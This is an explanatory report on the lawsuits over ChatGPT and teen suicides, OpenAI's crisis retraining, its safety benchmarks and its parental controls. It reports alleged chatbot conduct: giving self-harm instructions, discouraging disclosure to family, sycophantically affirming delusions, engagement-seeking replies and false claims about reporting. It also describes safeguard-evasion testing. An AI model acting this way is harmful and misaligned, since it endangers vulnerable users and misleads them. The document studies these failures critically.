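OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts dating back to several years before he used it. It also said he had described repeatedly reaching out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

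OpenAI also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reported. Its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm, and users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

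The misuse argument looks weak because a company that bans a use in its terms, writes rules for how its model should respond to it and runs a classifier to detect it has foreseen that use. The hundred referrals are a more serious point, but they do not contradict the family's account. A chatbot can give a crisis line in one message and instructions in another. OpenAI had described that pattern in August, when it wrote that ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first and break its safeguards many messages later.

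OpenAI also objected that the family had quoted selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said it had given the court the missing context and filed the transcripts under seal to protect Adam's privacy. By 17 December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The family's willingness to publish more suggests they do not expect the fuller record to defeat their case, though it doesn't show who is right about what caused Adam's death.

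### From seven suits to Proceeding No. 5431

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Shamblin was 23, and his parents allege that GPT-4o caused his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The plaintiffs in the other three are Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery.

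The lawyers then asked for coordination, a California procedure that places similar state lawsuits before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each suit keeps its own facts and its own claim for damages. The lawyers argued in their memorandum that every case involved the same defendants and the same version of the product, and that separate judges might issue inconsistent rulings.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the lawsuits. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit. Judge Stephen Murphy approved it on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 with twelve cases. He paused all twelve until a permanent judge took over, and barred new motions about discovery or the adequacy of the complaints in the meantime. The pause included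 the Raines' case, which they had filed ten weeks before the November plaintiffs sued.

Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the coordinated proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. In August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and told them he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The reported rulings are procedural and do not decide whether OpenAI is liable. Reports from 1 December 2026 mention no trial date or settlement.

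By then the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they would file more. The number of cases is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT does harm, because it also depends on publicity and on how many clients a few law firms can take. Tech Justice Law and its partners alone had brought a dozen suits against OpenAI before they filed four more in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

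New suits in California also involve harms other than suicide and delusions. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Such a case depends less on emotional attachment than on whether a chatbot should give individual medical advice at all.

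### The Habib case

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father Charbel alleges that Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy, which began when he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, turned into "dark philosophical statements" meant to keep him engaged. In late March Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. According to the suit, it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. On 22 April he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him.

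Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the coordinated proceeding began with suits over GPT-4o. Mathias died two months after OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT. By then, OpenAI had also introduced parental controls and retrained its models for users in crisis. If the allegations are accurate, replacing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

His lawyers also say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If this is true, OpenAI could not use one of the arguments it makes against the Raines, although parents and police can miss an illness that a teenager hides. OpenAI has asked the public to "reserve judgment" on such lawsuits because first filings often leave out many circumstances.

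### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict liability, a rule that applies only to products. Under strict liability, a driver whose new car has defective brakes does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Claims over services, such as a doctor's bad advice, generally require that proof.

OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT composes a different answer for each user, as a tutor would, and that the harm alleged in these suits came from the meaning of the words. The families can reply that OpenAI ships one model to millions of people, with the same memory feature and default settings, and that no employee exercises a tutor's judgement over a particular conversation. They also blame design choices that existed before Adam typed anything, such as human-like mannerisms and the lack of an automatic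 cut-off.

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after he used a companion chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint attributed the harm to design defects, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). That was an early ruling by a trial court in another state, so Judge Schulman is free to disagree with it. He could also apply product law to the memory feature or the missing cut-off but not to the content of a single reply.

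Losing on this point would not end the families' cases, because negligence law also covers services. The families would then have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew and why the company's choices were unreasonable, so internal warnings and test results would become even more important.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the platform. The law does not protect anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. OpenAI's model composed ChatGPT's replies to Adam, so Section 230 looks like a weak defence against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, even if OpenAI were to argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompts.

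The First Amendment offers AI companies a better argument. People have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and a novel or a philosophy book does not lose protection because a reader in despair finds it persuasive. If a company had to pay whenever a conversation about death preceded a suicide, it might stop its chatbot from discussing Seneca with anyone. This argument is stronger against the Habib case, which concerns philosophical conversation, than against the Raines' case.

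The families' best answer is that the right to free speech has never protected all speech. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and a person who gave a particular teenager instructions could not escape prosecution by calling them speech. But the crime requires intent, which a language model may not have. The families would have to show that people at OpenAI had the necessary intent, or rely on product and negligence law, which do not require it. The *Garcia* judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law. In their coordination memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged that appellate courts had decided very little about harm from chatbots.

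### How a plaintiff proves that a chatbot caused a suicide

The Raines have to show that defects in ChatGPT were a substantial factor in Adam's death. The defects need not be the only cause, so an existing illness could also have contributed. However, courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide, because they often treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant caused the person's mental state or had a duty to protect them.

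OpenAI's best argument is that Adam was already in danger. By his own account, his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and he might have found instructions elsewhere. The Raines can answer that many people live with such thoughts for years without acting on them. They can also point to what changed in his last months, when he spent hours a day talking with ChatGPT and received instructions and a reply that discouraged him from letting anyone find out.

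Chat logs make this suicide easier to examine than most, since they record what Adam wrote and how ChatGPT replied, but they can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had behaved differently. The court would have to judge that, and some alternatives support the family's case more than others. Adam might have searched the web if ChatGPT had only refused to give instructions. An alert to his parents in March, after the first attempt, would have given them several weeks to get him help. The claim about the missing alert therefore seems easier to connect to his death than the claim about the instructions alone, provided the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to send one.

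In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. As with psychosis, ChatGPT has so many users that population figures like this can't show whether it did any harm.

### The suits and OpenAI's announcements

| Date | Lawsuits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | | Publishes GPT-5 test results for conversations of several turns |
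| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Acknowledges that safeguards weaken in long conversations and lists planned improvements |
| September 2025 | | Introduces parental controls |
| 14 October 2025 | | Altman says the company can relax some restrictions |
| 22 October 2025 | The Raines add the allegation about loosened rules | |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits | |
| 25 November 2025 | | Answers the Raines in court and publishes its approach to such cases |
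| 3 February 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates twelve cases | |
| February 2026 | | Withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT; on 27 February announces plans for alerts to an adult user's trusted contact |
| August 2026 | Judge Schulman appoints the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | |
| 14 October 2026 | Habib and three other suits | |
| 1 December 2026 | The press reports 33 coordinated cases | |

The timing suggests that the Raine suit may have hurried OpenAI. The company published its plans on the day the family sued and released parental controls the next month. Those controls include notifications to parents, which the Raines also want a court to require. But OpenAI did not adopt everything the family asked for. If the Habib allegations are right, ChatGPT still did not automatically end a conversation about suicide in spring 2026. Altman also announced looser restrictions less than two months after the Raines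 sued, so the threat of liability did not always outweigh the wish to please other users.

Some of the work had begun earlier. OpenAI said, according to Fortune, that GPT-5, released before the suit, had already made progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. The company had also been surveying users about their attachment to ChatGPT since November 2024. A feature released a month after the suit was probably in development before it, though the suit might have changed its release date, its design or only the way OpenAI described it. Regulators were also pressing the company that autumn, and the timing alone can't separate their influence from the families'. Internal plans and messages from before 26 August 2025 could, and the plaintiffs can request them in discovery.

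## OpenAI's October 2025 retraining for users in crisis

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained to respond better to people in distress. Part of the work began before the Raines sued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation in June on what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. In August OpenAI named emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy as areas it was trying to improve. It described the retraining on 27 October, and for the first time estimated how many of its users showed signs of a crisis.

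### How OpenAI defined a good answer

The retraining covered conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked about suicide or self-harm, or seemed emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. OpenAI did not treat depression as a separate area because it thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute depression.

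According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), staff wrote a detailed guide, or "taxonomy", for each area. It describes the features of such conversations and the answers staff did and didn't want. They used real conversations, tests and user research to find where the model went wrong, and asked outside clinicians to check the definitions. Then they trained the model further, measured its answers again and revised whatever still failed.

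The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with this project. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, some rated answers from different models, and others gave only general advice. The total includes all these contributors, whether or not they approved the result.

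OpenAI also stated more explicitly in its Model Spec that the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

In one of two sample conversations showing the intended behaviour, a frightened user believes that aircraft over the house are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. The new model replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It expresses sympathy for the user's fear, offers breathing and grounding exercises, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or 988, the American crisis line. It contradicts the dangerous part of the belief without disputing that the user saw something in the sky, whereas GPT-4o had often agreed with everything a user said.

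In the other conversation, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people. The model replies that it aims to add to what people offer, not replace it, and then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. That question might help a lonely person work out what is missing from their conversations with people, but it also keeps the conversation going, which may be bad for a user who already relies too much on ChatGPT.

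### What the 0.07 per cent figure measures

Heidecke's team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Adding the three figures would count some people twice, because the same person can show more than one kind of sign.

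The 560,000 are people whose messages matched OpenAI's description of a possible emergency. Nobody examined them, so the number who were ill is unknown. The two numbers can differ greatly when the condition is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users were psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the system detected 80 per cent of them, or 128,000. If it also wrongly flagged just one in 1,850 of the other users, that would add about 432,000 people, for the same total of 560,000. More than three-quarters of the people flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI deliberately accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss more people in danger, but it does not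 say what share of its estimate they make up.

The estimate could also be too low. A person with delusions may never mention them to ChatGPT, or may express them in what looks like ordinary work, as Allan Brooks did when he talked about mathematics for three weeks. The yearly total can't be worked out from the weekly figure either, because the 560,000 may be mostly the same people each week or mostly new ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

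### How much better the new model was

OpenAI measured the improvement by estimating the rate of undesired answers in real conversations, asking clinicians to rate more than 1,800 answers, and having a language model grade answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
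| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 answers) | 52% (630 answers) | 42% (507 answers) |
| Answers that followed the guidelines in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

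All three measurements showed a reduction in undesired answers, but the size varied widely. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, these answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent of the total, a reduction of 89 per cent. OpenAI estimated a 65 per cent reduction in real use, and the clinicians found 39 per cent. One would expect the clinicians' figure to be the largest, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which outside testers judged less safe than GPT-5.

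The choice of test conversations probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Almost any other model would score higher on those cases, even one that was no better overall. The automated grader also applied the same OpenAI policies that guided the training. The clinicians could use their own judgement, so their estimate is the most cautious.

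Even the clinicians' figure does not show how many undesired answers remained. A fall of 39 per cent could mean a drop from 50 in every 100 answers to about 30, or from ten to about six. Platformer, a technology newsletter, took the result as a sign that OpenAI still needed to improve. The addendum gives a few absolute scores, including one for requests for self-harm instructions, the kind of help that the Raines say their son received. Safe answers to these requests rose from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent, so about one answer in nine still broke OpenAI's policy. The prompts were unusually hard, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use.

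The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and chance alone would produce much of that agreement. If two clinicians each approved 70 per cent of answers at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). OpenAI describes the reliability of the ratings as "fair". A score of 92 per cent on the automated test therefore means that the model usually followed OpenAI's guidelines, not that a psychiatrist would approve of 92 per cent of its answers.

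### The router

The retraining changed only the default model, so OpenAI relied on a router for people who had chosen a different one, such as GPT-4o. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. These models produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and OpenAI trains them to use it to work through the rules that apply. A conventional chat model starts its answer immediately, so it has less opportunity to connect a question about medicine doses, for example, with the user's having just described feeling hopeless.

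OpenAI began testing the router in September 2025, and some users who had picked GPT-4o were angry to receive answers from another model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that routing happens separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the model in use if asked. The replacement can be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive conversations.

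Switching models one message at a time limits how often the router overrides a user's choice. But someone who mentions suicide in one message and asks an ordinary-sounding question in the next could return to the less careful model while they still need the more careful one, unless the classifier also considers earlier messages. The users who objected had a reasonable complaint, since they had paid for a particular model and learned about the switch only if they noticed it or asked. But some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may have been among those it was harming.

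### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Neither a better model nor a router helps much if the model becomes less cautious as a conversation gets longer. At the start, the model tends to answer as it was trained to. After several hundred messages, as happened with Brooks, its own earlier replies make up much of the text it is continuing, and one overly agreeable reply makes another more likely.

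According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), its tests now typically use very long conversations in which older models have already behaved badly, and the new model has to break the pattern. For the October update, OpenAI also assembled a set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. That is much higher than the 73.5 per cent GPT-4o had scored for refusing self-harm instructions over several turns, although the tests differ and the scores aren't strictly comparable.

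Danger can also build up over messages that each look harmless. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which carry earlier warning signs forward so that ChatGPT can consider them in later answers. Members of the physician network who specialise in suicide prevention and forensic psychology helped decide when the system should create a summary and how long the information should remain relevant. NeuronFeed reported that in long single conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe answers by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many unsafe answers remained.

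OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. When OpenAI introduced the summaries, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions, so they would not have helped someone like Brooks.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for every new model. Results on these tests have since gone down as well as up.

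In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational than the previous chat model. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both new tests. In trials with real users, it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. The next model, GPT-5.2, scored higher in all three areas, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

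By 2026 OpenAI had added tests in which another language model plays a user in crisis. Unlike a scripted user, a simulated one reacts, so a bad reply early on can lead to a worse conversation later. Graders then check every reply in the conversation and not just the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, gives these shares of safe replies:

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
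|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score was statistically significant, and it makes a larger difference over a whole conversation than in a single reply. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 51 per cent chance of containing no unsafe replies at the June rate, but only a 12 per cent chance at the August rate. In practice failures probably cluster, so a larger share of conversations would contain no unsafe replies, and the others would contain several.

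OpenAI released the August models anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesired answers when it tried them with real users. This is somewhat reassuring, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But OpenAI had said in November that such trials give imprecise results for rare events. In a trial with a million users, about 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and only a fraction of those would receive a bad answer, so a moderate increase could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the models and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

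The following month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in tests with simulated users. It also made significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intention. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors in the tests with simulated users.

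Text scores may not carry over to spoken conversation, which OpenAI tests separately. OpenAI reported that, with its GPT-Live-1 voice model, safe answers rose from 89 to 96 per cent on self-harm and stayed at 90 per cent on mental health. On emotional reliance they fell from 88 to 82 per cent, a change too small for the test to distinguish from chance. A larger test would be useful because a warm voice would probably affect reliance most.

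### Independent tests

Outside researchers broadly confirm that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition. It still missed harmful patterns over longer conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the study of emotional use also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

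In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The models dated from May 2024, when GPT-4o was released, to July 2026. Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when the subject came up less directly, as in creative writing and role-play about suicide. A request for such a story may come from a novelist or from someone describing his own plans, so a model that refuses every request also turns away novelists.

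OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. Most outside testers use an API, which may lack ChatGPT's router and other safeguards, so they may find more failures than app users would encounter. However, Transluce depended on the companies it was testing for some of its information.

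Results were less favourable on *DistressBench*, a test by the AI company Scale AI. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that in about 35 per cent of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised that the user was in distress but did not refer them to a crisis line or similar help. The headline is misleading because the figure refers to conversations, not chatbots. Failures were most common in conversations of several turns, where models offered sympathy instead of a referral. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes the same pattern of good detection and poor referral, apparently from the same research.

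This result is compatible with Transluce's. A sympathetic reply that gives no dangerous information and no phone number passes a test for harm but fails a test for referrals. Both testers could also be right about progress, because a model can improve a great deal and still omit the referral a third of the time.

Problems other than suicide may receive less protection. *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 16 psychiatric conditions, using prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached 100 per cent in some tests. Most distressed people do not try to defeat safeguards, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the difference between conditions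 casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to address depression mainly through its work on suicide, since a depressed person can come to harm without mentioning suicide.

An audit in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), also used simulated users, and clinicians checked its automated judgements. Across 810 conversations, the chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). A reply can do this without breaking an obvious rule, for example by reassuring an anxious person for the tenth time about the same fear.

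OpenAI has since accepted that emergencies are too narrow a test. In September 2026 it released an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says the benchmark covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and support for other people as well as crises. Other researchers can use it to check OpenAI's scores, which they cannot do with its internal tests. But a company can train its models towards any public benchmark, so high scores will become less informative over time.

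### Refuse, refer or keep talking

The benchmarks give conflicting results partly because clinicians disagree about how a chatbot should respond when someone mentions suicide. It can end the conversation, give a hotline number, or stay and talk, and scoring a response requires a judgment about which of these counts as a good answer.

Giving a hotline number is the easiest to defend, because it puts the person in touch with a trained human. But Platformer points out that users can easily ignore such messages. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Vasan praised GPT-5 because it offered more than a generic recommendation to call a hotline. A reply of that kind might impress the Stanford psychiatrists and still fail DistressBench if it left out the number.

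The argument for continuing the conversation is that a person who feels heard may hold on until someone can reach them. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to continue, while the other four rarely or never did. Sentio also presents the opposing argument that a system with little ability to keep anyone safe should stop and firmly direct the person to a crisis service or someone they trust. A chatbot's safeguards are also weakest in long conversations, and these may leave the user more dependent on the chatbot and less inclined to call anyone.

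OpenAI combined the last two. In its sample reply to the user who feared the aircraft, the model gives the 988 number and then writes "Let's keep talking." This suits someone who would take a refusal as rejection, provided the replies stay safe throughout the conversation. The argument for stopping or alerting someone else is much stronger when a person has already received the number many times and is still describing a plan, so a single rule is likely to serve one of these two users badly.

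Sentio acknowledges that it is unknown which approach reduces risk. OpenAI's published figures and the independent tests score the chatbot's replies. They do not measure whether people slept, called a friend, saw a doctor or survived, so there is no evidence yet that the October update improved users' outcomes. It is reasonable to expect that fewer replies containing instructions or confirming delusions would prevent some harm, but it is much less clear that a warmer reply or an extra hotline number would.

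OpenAI could learn more by randomly assigning users in distress to one of two replies that clinicians consider equally acceptable, and later asking those who agree to take part whether they contacted anyone for help. Among ten million weekly users, about 15,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, enough to detect a modest difference in how many sought help if a fair share of them answered. Deaths are too rare for such a trial to measure reliably, and the people who did worst would be the least likely to answer.

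## Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

On 29 September 2025, nearly five weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, a first step towards involving other people when a teenager using ChatGPT is in distress. The retraining in October changed what ChatGPT writes to these teenagers but did not involve anyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI combined the controls with newer features in ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media tested that version and that October called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

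### Linking a parent's account to a teenager's

The controls work only after a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. The parent sends an invitation by email or phone, and nothing happens until the teenager accepts. Teenagers can also invite a parent. Once the accounts are linked, the teenager can see the settings the parent manages but can't change them. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives these defaults for the main ones:

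| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content (graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, extreme beauty ideals) | On |
| Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Saved memories | On in most places |
| Voice mode | On |
| Image generation | On |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off |
| Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

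A parent who links accounts and changes nothing else gets the content safeguards and safety alerts, but no limit on hours. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March 2025. A parent in that position could use Quiet Hours to block late-evening use, but would first have to suspect a problem, because linking accounts does not let parents see conversations, chat history or current activity.

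Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. A teenager can avoid that notification by keeping the linked account and opening another with a different email address. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its safeguards are "not foolproof", and it advises parents to talk with their children about how they use AI. One argument for keeping the link voluntary is that a teenager who agreed to it has less reason to evade it. Another is that some teenagers have no parent who would take part, although they may be the ones who most need an alert.

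Few parents may be using the controls. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky warned that such tools do not help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they wrote that outsiders did not know how many families had linked their accounts, how quickly alerts arrive, or how often the system misses a case.

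The missing number, the share of families that link accounts, can matter more than the accuracy of the alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of families link accounts and that the alerts catch 80 per cent of crises on those accounts. Parents would be alerted to 8 per cent of all crises. Perfect detection would raise that to 10 per cent, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 16 per cent.

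### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI expects some false alarms but prefers them to failing to alert a parent. In 2025 it was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for instance if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

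One alert that Common Sense Media's testers received in August 2026 began, "We recently detected a prompt from your child", and said that the prompt might relate to suicide or self-harm. An alert can also include advice and sources of help, but it leaves out the teenager's words and the rest of the conversation. The alerts the testers received also didn't give the time of the prompt, so a parent reading the email couldn't tell whether it was sent minutes earlier or the previous evening.

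OpenAI withholds the conversation to protect the teenager's privacy. There is also a safety reason, because a teenager who expects a parent to read every word may stop confiding in anyone. Adding the time would reduce privacy very little and would help the parent judge how urgently to act.

Alerting a parent can endanger a teenager if that parent is abusive. Common Sense Media's testers invented a 14-year-old, Amara, whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. In a conversation about suicide, she told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The testers counted the absence of an alert as a failure, although an alert could have put a real teenager in her position at greater risk. OpenAI's reviewers might in principle withhold an alert in such a case, but that can't explain the result, because the testers' other invented teenagers triggered no alerts either.

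Parents who are told that their child may be suicidal can lock away medicines, stay with the child overnight and find a doctor. Clinicians who treat suicidal teenagers usually involve a parent for these reasons, but they can first ask whether home is safe and turn to child-protection services if it isn't. OpenAI tries to address the risk of an unsafe home through human review and a promise to share only what is needed to protect the teenager. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for minors, recommends that "trusted adults" supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. But each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, who may be abusive. Adults who use OpenAI's separate Trusted Contact feature can choose whom the company should notify. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would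 solve part of the problem.

Teenagers also need to know that the alerts exist. In one test on a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT falsely told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact parents. It had also falsely told Allan Brooks that it was reporting his conversation to OpenAI. In both cases, the model did not control the reporting system it described.

### Rules for users under 18

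In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the four commitments they are based on: putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and support, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being open about what they can expect. The principles follow the Teen Safety Blueprint, OpenAI's general plan for its younger users.

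The new principles for teenagers add to the rules for adults, which still apply. ChatGPT should take extra care with suicide, drugs, dangerous stunts, body image, and sexual or romantic role-play. It should also steer teenagers towards trusted people offline, and towards emergency services if the danger is immediate. It should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver, although an adult may reasonably want help keeping an illness private from relatives.

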